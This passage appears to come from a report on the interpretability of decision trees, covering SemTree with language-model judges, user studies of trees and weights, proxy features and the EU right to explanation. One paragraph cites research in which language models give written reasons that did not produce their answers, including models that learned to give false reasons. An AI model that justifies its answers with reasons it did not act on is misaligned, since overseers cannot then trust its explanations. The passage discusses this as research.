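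The third branch helps only if the judge uses it at the right times. *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers deleted the part of a spectrum that contained the evidence for the answer. Jev never chose "undetermined", though each version of the test had only 16 instances. Reading spectra is a very different task from reading rules, and Jev does use Unknown on ShARC. But according to earlier research cited in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), large language models also tend to answer instead of abstaining when the text they receive is insufficient.

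### Repairing single nodes

SemTree stores the questions, the answers and the tree separately, so a person can correct one without changing the others. A reviewer who finds a wrong answer selects the right one and copies the passage that supports it. The software then runs the case through the tree again. Confirmed corrections can later serve as training data for the judge.

Gao and colleagues tested repairs on BANKING77, a dataset that sorts bank customers' queries into 77 intents. The judge here was a model they trained themselves, and the test set had 3,079 queries. Accuracy rose in two steps:

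| Version | Accuracy | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 82.04% | 309 |
| New threshold for turning the judge's scores into answers | 84.83% | 253 |
| 14 reworded questions and a judge retrained on 83 corrected answers | 86.16% | 223 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from the threshold, which isn't a repair of a single node. The corrected answers and reworded questions together added 1.33 points.

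Errors were unusually easy to locate in this experiment. Each question asks whether a query belongs to a certain group of intents, so the correct intent determines the correct answer to every question. Of the original tree's 553 wrong decisions, 542 had at least one wrong answer on their path. ShARC has no such answer key, so a reviewer would have to judge each answer individually.

The third dataset, EVADE, contains Chinese shopping listings. One clause of its advertising policy forbids explicit claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns the development of minors. When Jev received the whole clause as one question, it flagged 42 listings, 24 of them wrongly. Gao and colleagues split the clause into a question about the claim and a question about the exemption. False positives fell from 24 to 5, but the tree missed three violations that Jev had caught with the single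 question.

These numbers come from just 65 listings. The tree was right on 15 of the 20 it flagged, which is compatible with a true rate of about 53 to 89 percent. The listings also came from the development set, and the paper gives no result for this clause on separate test data.

A language model can make repairs too. Gao and colleagues trained one to add questions, rebuild parts of the ShARC tree and undo changes that lowered the score. It raised accuracy on 349 development cases from 64.47 percent to 73.35 percent in one evaluation session and 70.20 percent in another. That is a larger gain than any other repair achieved, but Gao and colleagues don't report the edited trees' accuracy on the 8,276 test cases.

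### The seaweed-calcium listing

One of the three missed violations was a listing for a "height-growth artifact" made of imported seaweed calcium with magnesium and zinc. Jev correctly answered yes to the question about the claim. It also answered yes to the exemption question, with a probability of 0.51, although the listing mentions no child, teenager or age. The software therefore applied the exemption and reported no violation of the clause.

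When a reviewer changed the exemption answer to no, the violation appeared, and the results for the policy's other five clauses stayed the same. This makes the exemption question a pivotal test for this listing. The record lists the question, the criteria, the answer and the branch, so readers can see exactly how the question affected the result.

The record doesn't show why Jev answered yes. It may associate height supplements with children, or it may have leaned towards "yes" for some reason unrelated to minors. The reviewer can see that the answer is wrong by reading the listing, but can't tell which other listings will produce the same mistake. Correcting the answer also doesn't change Jev, so it may get a similar product wrong the next day.

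The probability can at least help identify doubtful answers. The tree sends an answer with 0.51 down the same branch as one with 0.99, but a designer could have a person check every answer below some limit, though this would miss wrong answers with high probabilities. To set the limit, the designer would need data from the same task, because Tang and Zheng found that the reliability of Jev's probabilities varies between tasks. Answers close to a tie can also depend on the order of the options. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that three typed decision models always return the first option when two are equally probable, though Jev is generally less sensitive to order than some competing models.

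### Does the judge follow the criteria?

No independent group appears to have tested SemTree yet, but several have tested its judges. Their results raise doubts about the written criteria, which are the only place where a rule's writer can define what counts as, say, "concerning minors".

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no" in 1,200 questions in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*. In one example, "yes" meant that no human attention was needed after the swap. The request stated the new definitions in full, so a model that follows them should choose the same definition as before and give the opposite answer. Jev switched to the other definition on 32.5 percent of the questions. Laya, an open model that SemTree also supports, switched on 76.9 percent. When the options were named 0 and 1, Jev switched on 2.1 percent and Laya on 6.5 percent.

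These figures show that a familiar option name can outweigh the text that defines it, so narrowing a criterion may have less effect than its author expects. They don't estimate SemTree's error rate, because no sensible author would define "yes" as no. Azizi and colleagues tested the effect of definitions more directly. When they deleted every definition from a set of ordinary classification tasks, the accuracy of one Laya model stayed at about 85 percent.

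SemTree could easily use neutral option names, because the program that builds the tree only needs three distinguishable answers. Neutral names helped on the two-option questions in both studies. But on questions with three to sixteen options, Sun and colleagues found that replacing the option names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4 to 27.8 percent, so a designer would have to test the change with the judge that SemTree will use.

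*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that typed decision models were robust to changes in the names and order of options, except that GPT-6 Luna Decisions was sensitive to order. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), however, found that framing and scoring instructions altered decisions or ratings. The results seem to depend heavily on the model and the task, which is another reason to check a sample of SemTree's answers before relying on its questions.

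### Recorded paths and written reasoning

A language model could also judge the seaweed listing in one step and write out its reasons. Those reasons might be more detailed than SemTree's record, but they may not have produced the answer. Gao and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which an irrelevant feature biased a model's answer, and the model justified the answer in writing without mentioning the feature. Also that year, Lanham and colleagues cut off or corrupted the written reasoning, and the answer often stayed the same. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in models built for reasoning. The models in *Pando* that learned to give false reasons are an extreme case.

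SemTree's software uses each recorded answer to select the next branch, so if a reviewer changes an answer, the case must take the new branch. Changing a sentence of written reasoning, by contrast, may have no effect.

A tree with three questions replaces one unexplained answer with three, but the three are easier to check. Anyone can see in a few seconds that the seaweed listing doesn't mention minors, and the tree shows what follows from this. If the model gave a direct verdict on the whole clause, a reviewer would first have to guess whether it had missed the claim or misapplied the exemption.

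Language models can also help build a tree without answering its questions. In *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), a language model proposes rules for tabular data, and a statistical procedure arranges them in a tree. Anyone can check a condition such as "humidity above 75" against the table, without a judge. But this only works if the table has a column for the relevant fact, and a shopping listing has no column for whether its claims concern minors.

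## What readers can learn from the rules about a model's choices

A reader can easily check a single condition, but predicting what a whole model will do is harder because the reader has to find the right conditions among many and combine them correctly. Several research teams have measured how well people do this with models small enough to fit on a screen.

### Tables, trees and weights

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four formats: decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and oblique rules. Oblique rules compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. Participants answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

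The five rules of the three-way weather tree make a small table of this kind:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny | sunny | overcast | rain | rain |
| Humidity | high | normal | any | any | any |
| Wind | any | any | any | windy | calm |
| Prediction | don't play | play | play | don't play | play |

Tables may have done well because every morning matches exactly one column and each feature has its own row, so a reader always knows where to look for the wind. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) adds that the participants in the experiment were business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked whether a statement was consistent with a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The models had only two classes. People who work with trees every day might do better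 with trees.

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared small trees with another common format, in which the reader multiplies each feature by a given weight and adds up the results. The 340 online participants predicted how a neural network would classify mushrooms or wines described by six features. Both the trees and the weights were surrogates for the network. One group saw trees, another saw weights and a third saw a mixture. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others. Afterwards, they had to change one feature of a case so that the network's prediction changed.

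The clearest differences between the two formats were:

| Task | Correct with a tree | Correct with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the class of mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the class of wines, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the prediction for wines | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would get half of the predictions in the first two rows right. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7 to 63.9 percent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 percent for wines, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. With weights, someone who remembers only that alcohol counts for a class and vinegar taint counts against it can still make a rough estimate, while with a tree, forgetting one threshold can lead the reader to the wrong branch. In a preliminary study with 24 students, one participant remembered a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72.

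The low scores for changing a prediction are partly due to the surrogates. Rawshan and colleagues selected cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network on 90 percent of them, but that level of agreement isn't guaranteed for cases that participants edit. A participant could change the tree's prediction by moving a value across its threshold and still fail to change the network's. The results therefore don't show how well people can find a pivotal test when the tree itself makes the decision.

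Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and didn't take part, so the figures describe readers who had already shown they understood the format. The paper also uses a computer model of human reasoning to estimate that following the wine tree takes 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.1 seconds for using the weights intuitively.

### Rules that readers write themselves

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, let people rewrite the rules. Their 43 participants, recruited at a university, predicted a neural network's decisions about income, house prices and heart disease. Some could only read a tree that approximated the network. Others edited a tree, which the software then converted into a network, and some of these editors also received suggestions from a program called CoExplain. Everyone predicted each decision with the tree hidden and then again with the tree visible:

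| Task | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6%, then 77.1% | 80.6%, then 87.5% | 81.4%, then 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6%, then 61.9% | 82.5%, then 89.6% | 80.6%, then 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5%, then 74.4% | 89.2%, then 92.8% | 84.4%, then 93.9% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the editors' lead to active learning, since people remember what they have produced themselves. However, the editors were predicting the behavior of a network built from their own rules, while the read-only group's network was trained on data designed to conflict with a guideline everyone had read beforehand. Some of the lead must come from this difference, and the experiment can't show how much.

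The edited models were also less accurate on test cases of the same kind as the original network's training data. The read-only model was right in 78.9 percent of these cases, the models edited without suggestions in 59.8 percent, and those edited with suggestions in 69.9 percent. On data that followed the guideline, the edited models did better, with 71.4 percent accuracy without suggestions and 75.7 percent with them, compared with 49.5 percent for the read-only model. Editing took an average of 7.2 minutes without suggestions and 3.4 minutes with them.

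The read-only results are more worrying for anyone who offers path rules as explanations. The trees matched their networks in about 97 percent of cases, so a reader who traced the visible tree without a mistake would have predicted nearly every decision. The actual scores were between 62 and 77 percent, although no tree had more than four levels. One participant objected that a branch predicted a low price for a house with more bedrooms, when "logically it should be high". Readers may replace a condition they find implausible with their own expectation, and so predict what they think the model should do instead of what it does.

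### Are shorter rules clearer or more convincing?

Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people 98 questions about trees of different shapes and sizes. The best predictor of difficulty was question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf needed for the answer. In the yes/no weather tree, a question about an overcast morning has a depth of 1, while a question about case 11 has a depth of 4. Both questions concern the same tree, so counting its leaves can't distinguish them.

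This favours short rules for explaining a single prediction. The evidence on the size of whole models is less consistent. Piltaver and colleagues cite a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 50 students compared pairs of models, and report that more complex models tended to be less understandable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) also found that people had more trouble predicting the output of longer models, but Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that larger models can be easier to understand. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between trees with two and three levels, though a one-level difference could easily be too small to show an effect. None of the experiments described here compared a full path rule with its shortened version, so they don't show whether removing redundant conditions helps readers, though it plausibly does.

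People do not necessarily find an accurate rule convincing. Before their main study, Chen and colleagues watched 14 students build rules with a more accurate guideline in front of them. Most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning. One said that the more she concentrated on accuracy, the less she used logic.

Participants in the main study had mixed reactions to simplification. One found a simplified tree easy to understand "at a glance", but another complained that the program had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from the house-price rules. A third readily accepted a more complex tree because their own was so simple. These are individual comments, but they fit a classic result by Tversky and Kahneman. Many people judged that a woman described as politically active was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. An extra condition can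 never make a description apply to more cases, but it can make the description sound more believable. People who choose rules by how convincing they sound may therefore keep unnecessary conditions.

### What a rule discloses

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes between explanations that only name the features a model used and explanations that describe how it used them. A heat map over a photograph is the first kind, because it marks the important areas without describing what the model did with them. Rules from a tree describe how the model used the features, because they include the boundaries it applied to them.

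The rule "if sunny and humidity above 75, then don't play" from the numeric golf table shows that the model used the outlook and a humidity cutoff of 75, and that it did not use temperature or wind on this path. A reader who also has the values for a particular morning can see how close that morning was to the cutoff. The rule gives the same prediction for a humidity of 76 as for 95, but a small measurement error could change the prediction only at 76.

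The reader needs other rules besides this one to find out what change would alter the result. The neighbouring rule shows that lowering the humidity to 75 leads to "play". Changing sun to rain leads to "play" only if it is calm. A program can find all such changes by running altered versions of the case through the tree, and an explanation can then list the smallest ones next to the path.

All this assumes that the rule comes from the model that made the decision. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation introspective if it comes from the decision process itself, and a post-hoc rationalisation if an observer without access to that process could have produced it. They warn that users may be unable to tell the difference. A rule from a surrogate can look the same as one from the model itself, even though the surrogate may use different variables. They accept a plausible rationalisation when a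 service robot has surprised its owner, but want an introspective explanation for an accident investigation or a legal complaint.

A rule also doesn't show how its tests were chosen. In the yes/no weather tree, "if overcast, then play" doesn't show that humidity was a close second choice for the root test, or that deleting one morning from the data would have put it first. Sheh and Monteath reserve the term "model explanation" for accounts that include how a model arose from its training data. Their example is an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its operators would want to know which features led to the mistake and what in the training caused it, because the cause could indicate where else the system will go wrong.

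Trees make it fairly easy to explain why the learning program chose one feature over another. The program already calculates the gain of every candidate test, and Sheh and Monteath suggest keeping this kind of information from training. A stored record could list the two or three best candidates at each node, their gains and the number of cases used to calculate them. This would explain why the program selected a feature, but not why the feature is associated with the outcome in the data.

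### A postcode that stands in for something else

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 loans, half of them to people in a northern postcode and half to people in a southern one. Borrowers with secure jobs default 10 percent of the time and those with insecure jobs 40 percent of the time, wherever they live. The lender never recorded job security, but insecure jobs are more common in the south:

| Postcode | Secure jobs | Insecure jobs | Defaults | Default rate |
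|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 80 | 16% |
| South | 200 | 300 | 140 | 28% |

The lender refuses applicants whose expected default rate is above 20 percent. A tree grown from the recorded data splits on the postcode and produces the rule "if the postcode is southern, refuse". The rule is short, has no redundant conditions, and describes exactly what the software does.

The postcode is a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome because it is correlated with something else. Its Gini gain is only 0.007. If the table had a column for job security, that column would have a gain of 0.043 and the program would split on it instead. After that split, the postcode would have no gain, because the default rate among people with equally secure jobs is the same in both postcodes. This can't be detected from the rule or by the lender's software, because the table doesn't record job security.

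If a southern applicant moves north, the lender's decision changes from refusal to approval, but the applicant's risk of default stays the same because the job hasn't changed. The postcode test is therefore pivotal for the decision, even though living in the south doesn't cause default. A tree learns only from associations in its table, so finding causes requires an experiment or further assumptions about how the features affect each other.

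Suppose that 400 of the 500 southern borrowers and 100 of the 500 northern ones belong to an ethnic minority, and that within each postcode job security doesn't depend on ethnicity. Among these 1,000 people, the rule refuses 80 percent of the minority and 20 percent of everyone else, even though neither the rule nor the table includes ethnicity.

The groups differ in risk because more of the minority have insecure jobs, but that difference doesn't justify the rule's result. Among people with secure jobs, who all have the same 10 percent risk, the rule refuses 160 of 240 minority borrowers (67 percent) and 40 of 360 others (11 percent).

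A rule based on job security would treat people with the same risk alike, but it would still refuse 52 percent of the minority and 28 percent of everyone else. Whether this is fair depends on whether fairness requires equal treatment at equal risk, similar refusal rates, or something else, such as asking why minority borrowers have less secure jobs. People have to decide that themselves. To apply their answer to a model, they need data on the groups and the outcomes, which a path rule doesn't include.

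A visible postcode condition is still useful because it gives an auditor an obvious place to start. In a model that combines hundreds of features, the same proxy could go unnoticed for much longer.

### A simple comparison in fifty rules

Sometimes a model's rules obscure a simple pattern even though each rule is clear. Suppose another lender approves an application whenever monthly income is higher than monthly expenses. If $x$ stands for expenses and $y$ for income, the boundary between refusal and approval is the diagonal line $y = x$. Each test in an ordinary tree compares a single feature with a fixed number, so the tree can't test whether $y > x$ and has to approximate the diagonal with steps.

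Let both amounts be spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 euros. A tree that divides expenses into four equal bands would approve applications as follows:

| Monthly expenses | Approve if income is above |
|---|---|
| up to 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | 3,750 |
| 5,000 to 7,500 | 6,250 |
| over 7,500 | 8,750 |

This tree has eight leaves and gives the wrong decision for 1 applicant in 16. Someone with an income of 3,700 and expenses of 2,600 is refused a loan, while someone with an income of 3,800 and expenses of 4,900 gets one.

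With $n$ equal bands, the tree needs $2n - 1$ tests and has $2n$ leaves. Within each band, the errors form two small triangles, one on either side of the step. As a share of all applicants, they add up to

$$n \times 2 \times \tfrac12 \left(\tfrac{1}{2n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4n} .$$

An error rate of 1 percent takes 25 bands, which means 49 tests and 50 path rules. Halving that error doubles the number of rules.

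A reader could learn all 50 rules and still miss that the lender simply compares two amounts. A rule such as "if expenses are between 2,500 and 5,000 and income is above 3,750, then approve" is easy to understand, but a reader could mistake 3,750 euros for a meaningful limit. Removing redundant conditions doesn't help much. This rule doesn't need the lower limit on expenses, because smaller expenses also lead to approval at that income, but the remaining conditions still don't reveal the comparison.

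Adding a column for income minus expenses solves this, because the tree then needs only one test. An oblique rule, the fourth format in the 2011 experiment, could express the same comparison without the new column. Someone has to think of the column or choose a learning program that can combine features, so a tree's readability depends partly on choices made before training. If a tree has many small steps involving the same two features, a combination of them may be missing.

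### The dispute over inherent interpretability

Many writers call decision trees inherently interpretable, meaning that people can understand the model itself without a separate explanation. Rudin (2019) gives the best-known argument for using such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a separate explanation can't match a complicated model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. Where the two differ, the explanation gives a false account of the decision.

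Rudin also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features. In one of her examples, a list of three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences, plus a default, predicted rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with many more inputs. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats young men differently and can object to that. A defendant can also check whether the court has counted the earlier offences correctly, which is much harder when the calculation is secret.

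This is a strong argument for small models that actually make the decisions, though it doesn't extend to every tree. The postcode example doesn't refute it, because a complicated model can also use proxies, and they are less likely to be detected there.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and work through its calculations in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning. The 50-rule tree for income and expenses is decomposable, because every test compares a familiar amount with a number. But few people could keep the whole tree in mind, as simulatability requires. Lipton concludes that trees aren't interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

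He also points out that following one prediction through a tree takes far less work than understanding the entire tree. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, each case passes only ten of the 1,023 tests. This agrees with Piltaver and colleagues' finding about question depth. How easy a tree is to follow therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant checking one refusal may have no difficulty, while a regulator who wants to know how the model treats all applicants has a much larger task.

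Merry and colleagues propose to replace the intuition with a test. A model passes if someone can provide hypotheses and evidence for its separate parts and for how they combine, until they cover the whole model, in language that suits a particular audience and purpose. They intend passing to be sufficient for explainability, so a model that fails might still be explainable in some other way.

Decision trees easily meet Merry and colleagues' criteria because each path is the evidence for its own rule, and the paths combine simply, with exactly one applying to each case.

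The main example of a model that probably doesn't pass is a linear regression with 10,000 features. Each weight is easy to explain, but saying that all 10,000 contributions add up, while true, gives most people no useful picture of the model. The regression could pass only if its features formed meaningful groups, such as a patient's demographic data and laboratory results.

The same objection applies to large trees, and Merry and colleagues don't fully address it. One tree in the redundancy experiments used 2,429 paths to sort images of letters. Saying that exactly one of those paths applies is as true and as unhelpful as the statement about the regression. Merry and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say what a given path does, but they treat the combination of paths as simple however many there are. If a tree also had to give a useful overall picture, the letter tree would probably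 fail. The staircase tree could pass, but only after somebody recognised that its 50 rules together compare income with expenses.

To demonstrate the test, Merry and colleagues explain PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They make 12 statements about its separate inputs, four about groups of inputs and one about the whole model. The explanation is for academics who know predictive models, and the paper doesn't report whether doctors or patients understand it. They acknowledge that their criterion doesn't measure how good or useful an explanation is, so an experiment like Chen's or Rawshan's would still have to establish that.

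People disagree less about whether a tree is interpretable when they specify the tree, the reader and the task. The five-rule weather tree is interpretable by any of these standards. A reader can reconstruct single predictions from the letter tree, but calling the whole model interpretable would be an overstatement.

### The legal duty to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right to an explanation on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22.

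A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the company had arrived at the assessment, and the dispute eventually reached a court in Vienna, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

The Court ruled that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so that she can understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a company can't excuse itself by saying that its calculations are complicated. The explanation is meant to let people exercise their other rights under the GDPR, which include giving their point of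 view and contesting the decision.

For this kind of profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in the data would have led to a different result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

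When a small tree makes the decision, its path rules can explain much of it. For the applicant with expenses of 2,600 euros and an income of 3,700, the path shows that the lender used these two amounts and which limits it applied. The lender can also run altered versions of the application through the tree and report that either an income just above 3,750 or expenses of 2,500 would have led to approval. The applicant can then check whether both amounts are correct and point out that the income already covers the expenses.

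The path alone would be a weaker answer because it can include redundant conditions and doesn't show which changes would have altered the result. Printing the whole tree could be worse, since 50 rules closely resemble the detailed description of every step that the Court considered insufficient.

A rule from a surrogate raises a different problem, because the deciding model never used it. The judgment doesn't mention surrogates, but "actually applied" is hard to reconcile with such a rule. If a company explains a forest's refusal with a surrogate's rule, it should at least check that the stated change would alter the forest's decision. To do so, it only has to run the changed application through the forest.

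Even an accurate explanation might not reveal the strongest reason to complain. The first lender could tell a southern applicant that it used the postcode and would have approved the same application from the north. That may well meet the standard the Court described, but the applicant would not learn from it that, among people with secure jobs, the rule refuses minority applicants six times as often as others. Showing this requires the lender's decisions on many other people, along with their job security and ethnicity, which the lender in this example never recorded.
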